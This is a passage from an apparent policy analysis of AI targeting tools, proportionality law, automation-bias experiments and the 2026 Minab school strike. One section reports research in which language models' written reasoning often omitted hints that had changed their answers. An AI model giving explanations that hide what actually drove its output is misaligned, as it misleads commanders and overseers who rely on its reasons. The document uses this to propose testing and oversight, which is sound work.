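The other view relies on the word "expected". If an armed force knows that five in every 100 such strikes will hit apartment blocks, it can foresee those deaths as well as it can foresee deaths in the house next door. If they were left out, nobody would weigh the remaining risk of a mistake once an identification passed the required standard. Schmitt's proposal to discount a target's value for the chance of a mistake goes part of the way towards this view.

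The Quebec experts allowed for uncertainty about whether an enemy commander or civilians were in a building. But their example assumed the target was a military objective, so it does not settle what to do when it is unclear whether the building is one.

The commander can respect both arguments by setting a minimum standard of verification that no military advantage can lower, then including the remaining risk in the proportionality assessment. Even a lawyer who would leave the 3.0 deaths out of that assessment should accept them as a reason to check the building again, because attackers must take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm.

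### Weighing the two sides

At 95 per cent confidence, the commander weighs 8.2 expected deaths against a 68 per cent chance of protecting the crossing for six hours, and no formula gives the answer. A reasonable commander could probably approve the strike if the guns could otherwise stop the crossing and kill many soldiers. If the brigade has already crossed, the strike would cause the same expected deaths for only six hours of minor disruption, and would be very hard to defend.

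At 65 per cent confidence, the expected deaths triple to 24.6 and the chance of success falls to 47 per cent, so both sides of the comparison get worse. A commander who looked only at the tool's forecast of four deaths and its priority of 9.4 would miss both changes.

A commander can test a judgement by asking what would change it and by comparing it with earlier decisions. A commander who would approve the strike whether the expected deaths were eight, 25 or 60 has not really weighed those deaths. If the same commander refused a similar strike last week because it would probably kill six civilians, there should be a reason for accepting 8.2 expected deaths now, such as the brigade's need to cross.

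### Casualty cut-off values

Armed forces have sometimes tried to simplify these decisions with a number. Under a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a commander can approve a strike without asking a higher authority if forecast civilian deaths are below a set figure. The United States formally introduced the method in 2011, although US forces reportedly used a threshold of 30 deaths during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In some later operations the figure was zero, so any strike expected to kill a civilian needed senior approval. The Pentagon had dropped the method from its doctrine by 2018.

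A cut-off is meant to determine who decides whether to strike, not how many deaths are lawful. A strike that would kill two civilians for a trivial gain is disproportionate even if the cut-off is ten, and a strike above the cut-off may be lawful if the advantage is great enough. But Dorsey argues in *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) that such numbers come to define how much civilian harm is acceptable. She cites a *+972 Magazine* report in which a source said Israeli forces in Gaza could kill 20 civilians in a strike on a Hamas member without special permission. The Israeli military says it assesses each strike individually.

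An opaque forecasting tool can make a cut-off even less reliable. Suppose a senior officer must review any strike forecast to kill five or more people. If the tool undercounts and forecasts four deaths, the local commander can approve the strike without that review, even though the average from past strikes is 5.5 and the total with misidentification is 8.2. Staff in a hurry might also try different inputs until the forecast falls below five, and nobody would notice unless the software recorded every attempt.

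### The case against quantification

Cut-offs are one example of what Dorsey calls "quantification logics", which turn complex legal and ethical judgements into thresholds and statistical models. She thinks AI tools will worsen this existing trend by producing numbers faster and for more targets. History gives some support to her concern. During the Vietnam War, the US military scored villages on how far the South Vietnamese government controlled them, but subjective inputs and manipulation made the scores a poor guide to what was happening there.

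Dorsey warns that commanders may anchor on a first casualty estimate and adjust it too little when new information calls for a large change. They may also accept outputs without checking them, and those who do this repeatedly may lose the ability to make the judgement themselves. These risks are plausible, but the policy note contains no test of commanders making proportionality decisions, and the work it cites on loss of skill is about AI-assisted design.

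Some lawyers object that a tool that labels an attack "proportionate" or "excessive" compares the case with patterns in its training data, while the commander has to judge this attack in its own circumstances. If the training data were 1,000 strikes that officers had approved, the tool would learn what those officers tended to approve, including any unlawful decisions. Its output would predict what such officers would approve, and the commander would still have to decide whether the deaths expected from this attack were justified.

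Tools that only provide information can also influence legal reasoning. Suppose a screen shows every report of enemy activity near a building but leaves out the clinic on the same street. The commander may reason carefully from what is on the screen and still reach a bad decision, so the staff need to know which kinds of information the tool leaves out, as well as how accurate the rest is.

### The case for numbers

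These objections apply more strongly to numbers that replace the final judgement than to numbers that describe what may happen. A commander could easily ignore "a small risk of misidentification", but multiplying 5 per cent by 60 people shows that this risk accounts for more than a third of the expected deaths.

An armed force can also compare numerical forecasts with results. If commanders record an 80 per cent chance that enemy staff are present, but the staff are there in only half of those strikes, the force can correct later estimates. It could learn much less from phrases such as "likely to be occupied".

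Vestner goes further and expects AI to make the law more precise. Programmers need exact instructions, so states will have to specify terms they have left vague. For example, an armed force might decide that certainty below 80 per cent counts as doubt about whether a target is lawful. If allies share such figures, the law could become more precise, though Vestner acknowledges that states may prefer to keep their freedom of action.

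A more precise law might not protect civilians better, because states could agree on a permissive number. The need to program a value also does not show that the value is right. The US law of war manual warns that numbers may not settle whether harm is excessive, because the harm and the military advantage often differ in kind. A sensible compromise is to use numbers for the possible deaths and the chances of success, and to explain in words why the expected gain does or does not justify the harm.

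### Writing the legal tests into software

In *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) propose a way to combine opaque software with legal tests that people can inspect. They designed it for autonomous devices, but say a commander could also use one part as a "proportionality adviser". The commander would remain responsible for the attack.

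Their model treats each combination of target, weapon and method of delivery as a separate option. One part of the system, which may be opaque, recognises objects and predicts the possible results of each option. The system scores each result for military advantage and civilian welfare, multiplies each score by the result's probability, and adds up the products. A second part, which must be transparent, then applies the legal tests one by one. It checks whether another target would bring a comparable advantage with less harm, whether the harm is excessive, and whether any treaty forbids the weapon. It ranks the options that pass every test by military advantage.

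This would help a commander who now gets only a recommendation. If the system rejected the large bomb, the staff could see which test the bomb had failed and which figures were used in that test. They might find that the figures were based on a full apartment block next door, although its residents had left the day before.

Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is the hard part. Every commander would agree that five deaths are better than ten, but they might disagree about whether destroying a museum full of art is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside. The scores could come from a formula or from a program trained on human annotators' ratings, but either way, someone far from the battlefield has made part of the value judgement in advance. Someone also has to choose the ratio at which harm becomes excessive, because the law does not provide one.

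Smaller design choices can also change the estimate. The model counts only outcomes with a reasonable chance of happening. If a programmer set the minimum at 10 per cent, the model would leave out the 5 per cent chance of hitting an apartment block, and the expected deaths would fall from 8.2 to 5.2. The model also removes unlawful targets before the proportionality test, and its designers assume that this step works. The calculation could therefore leave out the remaining risk of misidentification.

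The published proportionality test also seems to contain a mistake. The civilian score goes up as harm goes down, and an option passes if its military score is no higher than the civilian score multiplied by a fixed ratio. Suppose the ratio is one and two attacks would do the same harm, so both have a civilian score of five. An attack with a military score of four would pass, while one with a score of eight would fail. This is the wrong way round, because a greater advantage should make the same harm easier to justify.

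The mistake is easy to correct by comparing the advantage directly with the harm. A reader can find it with simple arithmetic, but the same mistake in a neural network could go unnoticed through many decisions, which is a good argument for transparent tests.

### What to record

Additional Protocol I does not expressly require a commander to write down the reasons for a strike. But a commander who must be able to state the advantage clearly can usually record it as well, and the record shows what he or she knew before the result was clear. For the strike in the invented example, it might look like this:

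| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Output | Command post, score 87; four civilian deaths forecast; priority 9.4 |
| Version | The version in use, the date of its last test, and whether that test included dense cities |
| Age of inputs | Image from yesterday, intercepted call from last week, database entry from 2019 |
| Checks made | Drone crew watched for six hours and saw military radios and guards; no patients or families seen entering |
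| Range of harm | From none to 40 deaths if it is the post, with an average of 5.5; about 60 if it is an apartment block; 8.2 expected overall |
| Advantage | 68 per cent chance of stopping directed fire on the crossing for about six hours |
| Commander's reasons | The guns could stop the crossing; a smaller bomb would not reach the basement; waiting until after dawn would be too late |
| Reasons to cancel | The crossing is postponed, or families enter the building or the house next door |

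The software can fill in the version, the inputs and the time, which matters when the commander has only a few minutes. The commander should supply the reasons personally, because if a chatbot writes them, the record may contain a good argument that played no part in the decision. In an emergency, a voice recording of two or three sentences would be better than a polished statement written the next day.

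The record should include evidence against the strike, such as an analyst's doubts or a conflicting drone image. The force should also keep records of strikes that commanders refused, because approvals alone cannot show whether anyone ever rejected the tool's advice. After the attack, investigators should add their findings as a separate entry and leave the original forecast unchanged.

The reasons to cancel are also useful before the attack. The drone crew may not know why the commander approved the strike, but they can watch the house next door. If a family enters it ten minutes before the bomb is due, the crew will know they must call the commander.

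## Experiments on how people use machine advice and explanations

The checks described so far work only if people are willing to disagree with the tool when they have reason to. Many lawyers expect automation bias to prevent this. Psychologists have also found the opposite tendency, **algorithm aversion**, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Either tendency can lead to civilian deaths. An officer who defers too readily may approve an attack on an apartment block, while one who distrusts the tool may ignore a correct warning that families have moved in next to a target.

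### Tests on soldiers and cadets

Until recently, most of the evidence came from students and members of the public. One of the largest military studies is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments.

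Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision support system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

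The result is evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a machine suggests. But it only compares approval rates for two advisers, so it does not show how often people accept wrong advice. Participants could have trusted the machine somewhat too much and the human officers far too much. Measuring overreliance requires a task with a known right answer.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Japan. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

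People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier trials, where participants could see enough to work out the right answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time, against 18 per cent for the survey group. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, knowledge of AI and skill at the task.

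Testing also influenced the cadets, who changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference. A commander should give a performance record weight in roughly the same way, although in the experiment the description of testing had no connection with whether the advice was right.

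The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure is hard to interpret. The number of trials in the comparison is close to the total number of easy trials with AI advice, so it seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice, and keeping a correct answer does not show aversion.

An Australian experiment found almost no effect of machine advice in either direction. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets short films of a person approaching friendly troops and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Some films had labels that imitated AI object recognition, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions.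 With only 81 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

Senior officers are closer to the commander in the opening example, but the evidence about them covers only their attitudes. Officers who give sensible answers in a survey may still defer to a machine when they are tired. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 how much they would trust AI systems with different features. On a scale from zero to one, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems, 0.59 for the least precise, and 0.47 for those that caused the most civilian deaths. The officers also trusted AI less when it was fully autonomous.

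### Why some people give way

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which deference was much stronger. Participants saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. After they answered, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

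In the first experiment, 135 people reversed their initial identification 58 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 72 per cent initially to 54 per cent afterwards. In the second, 423 online participants did so 67 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. A machine that showed its answers in a text box changed nearly as many minds as a talking humanoid.

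The results probably differ from those with the Australian cadets largely because of what people could see for themselves. The cadets watched the scene while the labels were on the screen. Holbrook and colleagues' participants had only their memory of an image shown for about two-thirds of a second, and those who changed their minds had been less confident to begin with. A commander watching live video of a building is more like the cadets, while one who is given a forecast of three deaths and cannot see who is inside is more like the participants with the robot.

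Changing one's mind is sometimes the right choice. Suppose an analyst is right in 72 per cent of cases and a tool in 90 per cent, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases with only two possible answers, they will disagree about 32 times, and the tool will be right in 25 of those, so the analyst should usually accept the tool's answer. If the tool is only guessing, the analyst will be right in 72 per cent of the disagreements and should keep the original answer. The participants in the robot experiments had no record from which to judge which situation they were in.

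The size of the effect matters a great deal for target verification. In the earlier example, a tool flagged 180 military buildings and 98 civilian ones. Suppose an analyst working alone would recognise 80 of the 98 as civilian and would never wrongly reject a military building. The table shows the results if the analyst sometimes defers to the tool on those 80.

| How often the analyst gives way | Civilian buildings still on the list | Share of the list that is civilian |
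| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 18 | 9 per cent |
| 8 per cent of the time | about 24 | 12 per cent |
| 60 per cent of the time | 66 | 27 per cent |
| Always | 98 | 35 per cent |

The two middle rows use rates similar to those for the West Point cadets and the people in the robot experiment. Neither experiment involved classifying buildings, so the table is only an illustration. But it shows that, with the same analyst and tool, a review step can remove most of the errors or very few.

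### What a human reviewer adds

On average, a person and a machine together do not outperform whichever of them does better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI, such as chatbots. People with AI still did better than people without it, by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70 per cent of people working alone.

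But humans and AI together did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), an earlier review by the same researchers that mostly covered older kinds of AI, found a shortfall of 0.23. The two reviews share almost no experiments, so the finding does not seem to be limited to one generation of software.

There are good reasons to be cautious about applying the review's findings to targeting. The results varied widely between experiments, and the review puts speed, accuracy and creative quality on a single scale. Only 171 of its 1,955 measurements allowed a comparison between the human-AI combination and the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers did only small checks of their work.

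Still, an armed force cannot assume that adding a reviewer makes a good tool better. A tired analyst who looks at the same image as the tool may overrule it when it is right and defer to it when it is wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, but this finding is exploratory and does not prove that the division caused the improvement. It is consistent with the drone crew calculation, in which the crew improved on the tool's flags because they could see things it could not.

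### How software produces explanations

Developers often propose explanations as a way to help the reviewer. The three most common kinds come from quite different processes.

**Highlighted inputs** mark the parts of an image or file that most affected the output. Software can find them by hiding each part in turn and running the tool again. If the building's score drops from 87 to 52 when the software covers the aerials on the roof, but only to 80 when it covers the parked vehicles, the aerials get the brightest highlight. The software can also calculate how much the score would change if each pixel changed very slightly.

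Covering one part at a time can miss important evidence. If the aerials and the guards at the gate would each be enough for a high score, covering only one may leave the score at 87. The software would then highlight neither, although covering both might lower the score to 30.

**Counterfactual examples** describe a change to the inputs that would have led to a different answer. The software searches for a small change that lowers the score below a chosen threshold. It might report that the building would have scored under 50 if four vehicles had arrived each night instead of 12. This gives the staff something specific to check. But there are usually many such changes, and the one the software finds may be irrelevant or impossible, such as a building with half a roof.

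**Written rationales** are reasons that a language model can write before or after its answer. The model generates them as it does any other text, one piece at a time.

### Whether the explanation matches the calculation

Researchers call an explanation **faithful** if it reflects what the model actually used. An unfaithful explanation can still be convincing. If a tool picked out a building because of an old database entry, an explanation that cited guards and aerials would be misleading even if they were there.

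Some methods meant to highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's decision have failed simple tests. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced an image network's trained values with random ones, which destroyed everything it had learned. Some popular methods still produced almost the same highlights. They were mostly picking out edges in the photograph, so they revealed little about how the network made its decision.

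Anthropic researchers ran a similar check on written reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. If the hint changed a model's answer, the model had evidently used it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

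Those figures come from models that newer ones have since replaced, so they are weak evidence of how often a current military chatbot would leave out its real reasons. An armed force could find out by running the same test on its own system. Testers could add a false database entry that identifies a building as a headquarters to some files, then compare the results with and without it. If the entry changes the recommendation but the written reasons rarely mention it, commanders should not treat those reasons as an account of how the tool reached its answer, though they can still use the reasons as a list of claims to check.

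### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if it helps people tell good advice from bad. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong.

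Later work found that explanations do help in some conditions. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI that sometimes gave wrong answers. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. When checking the explanation took as much effort as solving the maze, people had little reason to check it.

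Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation. But the experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways, and people could have gained more on average without rejecting more wrong advice.

The Israeli study leaves a similar question open. According to its abstract, explanations reduced aversion to the tool and promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of its recommendations. Greater willingness to accept a machine's advice is an improvement if the advice is good, but it could kill patients if the tool has mistaken a clinic for a command post.

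For the building in the opening example, a useful explanation would therefore be one the staff can check quickly. If the tool highlights an aerial and shows the date of the image, an analyst can look for the aerial in this morning's drone video. Three fluent paragraphs about the enemy's command structure would take much longer to check, and a busy officer might be swayed by them and skip the check.

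### How far experts disagree about proportionality

For proportionality, it is hard to find a human who would get the answer right without a machine, so that ideal is a poor standard for judging these results. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) asked legal and moral experts in 11 countries, military officers in two countries and members of the public to make proportionality decisions. They examined whether people's answers converged, responded to relevant facts and resisted bias.

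The experts and officers responded well to the relevant facts, unlike the public. But *Unreliable Protection* reports that neither group reached a reasonable level of agreement. Legal knowledge and military experience apparently help people see what matters in a case without leading them to the same decision.

In an invented example, ten competent officers each name the highest number of expected civilian deaths they would accept from the strike on the command post in order to protect the river crossing. Their answers are 0, 2, 3, 5, 8, 10, 15, 25, 40 and 60. If the forecast is four deaths, seven of them would approve the strike. Five would approve it at 8.2, the figure that includes the risk of misidentification, and three at 24.6, the figure for a building that nobody has checked.

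So a better forecast changes some decisions, but who is in command can matter as much. This makes it harder to apply a legal standard based on what a reasonable commander would do. If competent officers disagree this widely, a court can hardly treat the middle answer as the only reasonable one, and it may be able to condemn only the extremes.

*In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical article about the study, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance. It suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person deciding. That may be good advice for training officers, but it gives civilians little protection from a well-meaning commander whose limit is 60.

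The standard requires more of a commander than this suggests. The experts and officers in the experiment did respond to the relevant facts, so a commander whose answer would be the same for eight deaths or 80 is not behaving like any of them. A decision also involves more than the final weighing. Competent officers may accept different numbers of deaths and still agree that someone should find out whether the building is a clinic. Courts can probably be stricter about how a commander reached the estimates than about how he or she weighed them.

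The disagreement is also a problem for any tool meant to decide what is proportionate. If developers trained one on the ten officers' answers, it might report a limit of nine deaths, midway between the fifth and sixth answers, even though none of the ten gave that number. The commander would see a single figure and no sign that competent people's answers had ranged from zero to 60.

People may be more sceptical of machines on moral questions than on factual ones. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethical decisions, participants often doubted that a robot had any moral authority, even when they agreed with it. No participant advised by a robot mentioned following it blindly. But people do not always notice what has influenced them, so their accounts are weak evidence that the advice had no effect.

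### Training, deciding first and showing uncertainty

Armed forces rely on training more than any other remedy, and the West Point results are consistent with it working. But Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show what caused the difference between the cadets and the public. The two groups differed in many ways besides training. The cadets also took part in 2025, while the public survey dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

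In the nine-country study, overreliance was greatest among people who knew a little about AI, so a one-hour introduction might give officers enough confidence to trust the tool without teaching them when it fails. Practice on cases where the tool is wrong seems more promising than a lecture on how neural networks work, although none of these experiments compared the two.

Telling people that the tool makes mistakes, without identifying which outputs to doubt, has had mixed results. The Australian cadets heard that the labels could be wrong and largely ignored them, including the correct ones. Holbrook and colleagues' participants heard much the same from the robot but gave way to it most of the time.

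**Deciding before seeing the advice** has better support. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues asked people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to make their own choice first, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it only if they asked. These measures reduced overreliance more than explanations did, though people tended to dislike the ones that worked best.

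Holbrook and colleagues suggest similar measures for life-or-death decisions, but did not test them. All of their participants gave an answer before hearing from the robot, and they still reversed it in most cases where the robot disagreed. The experiments had no group that saw the advice first, so reversals might have been even more common without this step. Answering first was not enough when people were unsure of their own answer.

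Deciding first also leaves a record of what the analyst thought before the tool had any influence. If an analyst writes "probably a clinic" and changes it to "command post" after seeing a score of 87, the commander can ask what new evidence justified the change. Without the first entry, the commander would see only that the analyst and the tool agreed.

**Showing uncertainty** may also help, but only to a limited extent. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested this by having people predict strangers' incomes with help from an AI. When they could see the AI's confidence in each prediction, they relied on it more when its confidence was higher. Their overall accuracy did not improve, because they had little knowledge of their own to add when the AI was unsure.

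A commander's staff can often get more information, so a low score could prompt them to send a drone, provided the score is calibrated for where they are using the tool.

### From the laboratory to operations

Few of these experiments resemble the decision in the opening example. Most participants worked alone for a few minutes on a task where nobody could die. A commander has a staff and a legal adviser, and may have days to plan a strike. But the commander may also be exhausted and under fire, and may have approved 40 similar targets that week.

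Laboratory experiments could understate automation bias. Participants in the robot and aircraft experiments often received bad advice, whereas a good military tool may be wrong only once in 50 cases. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen 49 correct flags has less reason to expect a mistake in the next one and less practice at spotting mistakes.

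The experiments also provide little evidence about how people respond when a tool gives no alert. The aircraft task measured whether people followed wrong advice, but could not measure whether they missed a danger because no alert appeared. If a tool does not warn of families in a building, an officer may assume there are none.

Distrust can be just as deadly. In 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Training that only taught officers to doubt machines could make such errors more likely.

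Individual psychology may matter less than orders. If a headquarters tells analysts to accept every flag above a certain score, or gives them 20 seconds for each one, even an analyst free of automation bias will approve bad targets. Armed forces could learn more by inserting known errors into realistic exercises, with full staffs and normal time limits, and counting how many get through. These exercises would test the whole process that a commander relies on, including the tool, the people and the rules they work under.

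## The strike on the school at Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The missiles were almost certainly American. US forces were using AI to help plan strikes on more than 1,000 targets that day, and many people suspected that a program had mistaken the school for a military site. Later reporting suggests the error came from an old record in a target database. The building had once belonged to a naval base, and the staff who developed the targets apparently did not know it had become a school.

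Much of this account comes from officials who spoke anonymously. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible (recalled in Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cites two unnamed officials for a similar preliminary finding. President Trump said in late June that he had not read the Pentagon's report, adding, "I don't think it was us."

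### The attack and the death toll

The fullest public reconstruction is the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The strike was on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40 a.m., and staff at the school started phoning parents, asking them to collect their children. At 10.15, state media announced the closure of all schools.

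Airwars (2026), a London-based group that tracks civilian harm, has collected testimony that the first missile hit the school between about 11.15 and 11.20, while many parents were still on their way. A teacher who survived said that a second missile followed less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said the second missile hit an area where staff had taken pupils for safety. Iran's education ministry said there were three strikes, but the Associated Press could not confirm how many missiles hit the school itself.

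The death tolls differ, partly because the explosions left many bodies unrecognisable.

| Who gave the figure | Deaths | Details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iranian authorities, March | at least 175 | Given to *The New York Times* |
| Iranian state media, March | 168 | Still on the Iranian football team's badges at the World Cup in the summer |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, 9 April | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month foetus |
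| Airwars, October | at least 157 | All identified by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under |

The last two figures are the most reliable because they are based on lists of names. The prosecutor also corrected the official toll downwards, which a government interested only in propaganda would have had little reason to do. Airwars puts the upper limit at 168.

### How the target record went out of date

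The school stood inside the same walled compound as a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Gizmodo, citing *The New York Times*, reports that the fence between the school and the base went up between 2013 and 2016. It also quotes a *Washington Post* reporter who pointed out that colourful murals at the school had been visible on Google Earth for at least eight years.

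The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the US military's main target database, still listed the building as a military site. According to *The New York Times*, officers at Central Command, the US headquarters for operations in the Middle East, used the agency's outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike.

A US government analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019 using a digital intelligence tool, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database. An unnamed official similarly told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years ago and that target developers never learned of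 it.

The official database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the system.

Staff also reportedly gave more general warnings. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) describes a former DIA analyst's testimony in a Sky documentary. The analyst said staff routinely told senior personnel that target records had gone years without review, although internal rules required a new check every three to five years. By this account, analysts had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran, and the agency's leaders considered this acceptable.

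The 2019 note about this building apparently did not reach the people choosing targets. If the former analyst is right, senior people did receive the general warnings, which did not mention Minab. A leader who knew that many records were out of date would have had good reason to order a fresh check of the strike list before the war, even without having heard of the school.

The military also keeps a no-strike list of protected places such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date. The office was updating it but stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff. Bryant spoke on the record, unlike most of the other officials.

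### The Maven Smart System and its language models

The American company Palantir makes the Maven Smart System. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) describes it as a program that combines satellite images, radar, reports from human sources and other data. Staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging items on a screen, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. Maven can also suggest targets, help staff rank ways of attacking them, and work out the fuel and munitions needed.

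Maven therefore covers nomination, ranking and planning in one program. The commander needs to know whether a target on its screen came from a computer vision program that found a vehicle an hour ago or from a database entry that someone typed ten years ago.

Reports disagree about what the language models inside Maven do. Albergotti's sources, most of them unnamed, say that Anthropic's Claude quickly scans and summarises relevant documents and that such models are a long way from making targeting decisions. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Hours before the strikes, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, but removing it from the Pentagon's systems would have taken months.

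Other reports describe a larger role. The Decoder says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that xAI's model Grok generated 2,000 of the about 5,000 targets US forces attacked within 96 hours.

These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. If a model pulled 1,000 existing entries out of a database and put them in order, one official might say it "generated" a target list and another that it "summarised documents". The people checking the list need to know which entries are new, because a new nomination needs evidence from scratch, while an old entry needs a check that nothing has changed. None of these reports shows that a language model chose the school.

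Albergotti's sources think the strike came about in a more conventional way. They say AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the base at Minab would have been a "deliberate" target, which planners select in advance. It was probably on a list that US staff had compiled over decades and military lawyers had examined.

### The pace of the campaign

Staff would have needed 333 hours, or about 42 eight-hour shifts, to review each of the first day's 1,000 targets for 20 minutes. The 20 minutes is an assumption, and would be enough time to compare two satellite images but not to investigate a doubtful building. At four hours per target, the review would have taken 500 shifts.

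A review may still have been possible. Staff could have checked fixed targets before the war, and Albergotti's sources say that reviewers normally check such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours beforehand. Doing 333 hours of work in 48 hours would take about seven people working at any one time. A force able to attack 1,000 targets in a day could presumably have found seven people. However, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI programme Project Maven, says that targeting had become a dying career field and that he could hardly find people for it even in 2017.

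Keeping the whole database current would take more people, but perhaps not an unreasonable number. If there are 200,000 potential targets in Iran and each must be reviewed every five years, analysts would have to review 40,000 a year. That would take about eight full-time analysts if each review took 20 minutes, or about 180 if each took a full working day.

The pace continued after the first day, with 5,000 targets in 96 hours, or about 52 an hour. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Woodcock and Dorsey also report that the Pentagon hopes eventually to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. If each review took 20 minutes, that would require 333 reviewers working at all times, or 1,000 eight-hour shifts a day. No military is likely to assign that many reviewers, so at that speed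 most targets would get a much shorter check or none.

The speed also may not have achieved much. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the head of Central Command reportedly told Washington by July that US forces had mostly exhausted their target list, but the war was still going on in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, says that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". A count of destroyed targets does not show how much each strike contributed to a mission.

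### Whether AI was to blame

The first detailed accounts attributed the strike to human error and poor data. In March, Albergotti's sources said that officials had missed subtle changes in satellite images, and that analysts had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because software can take in far more information than a human-led system.

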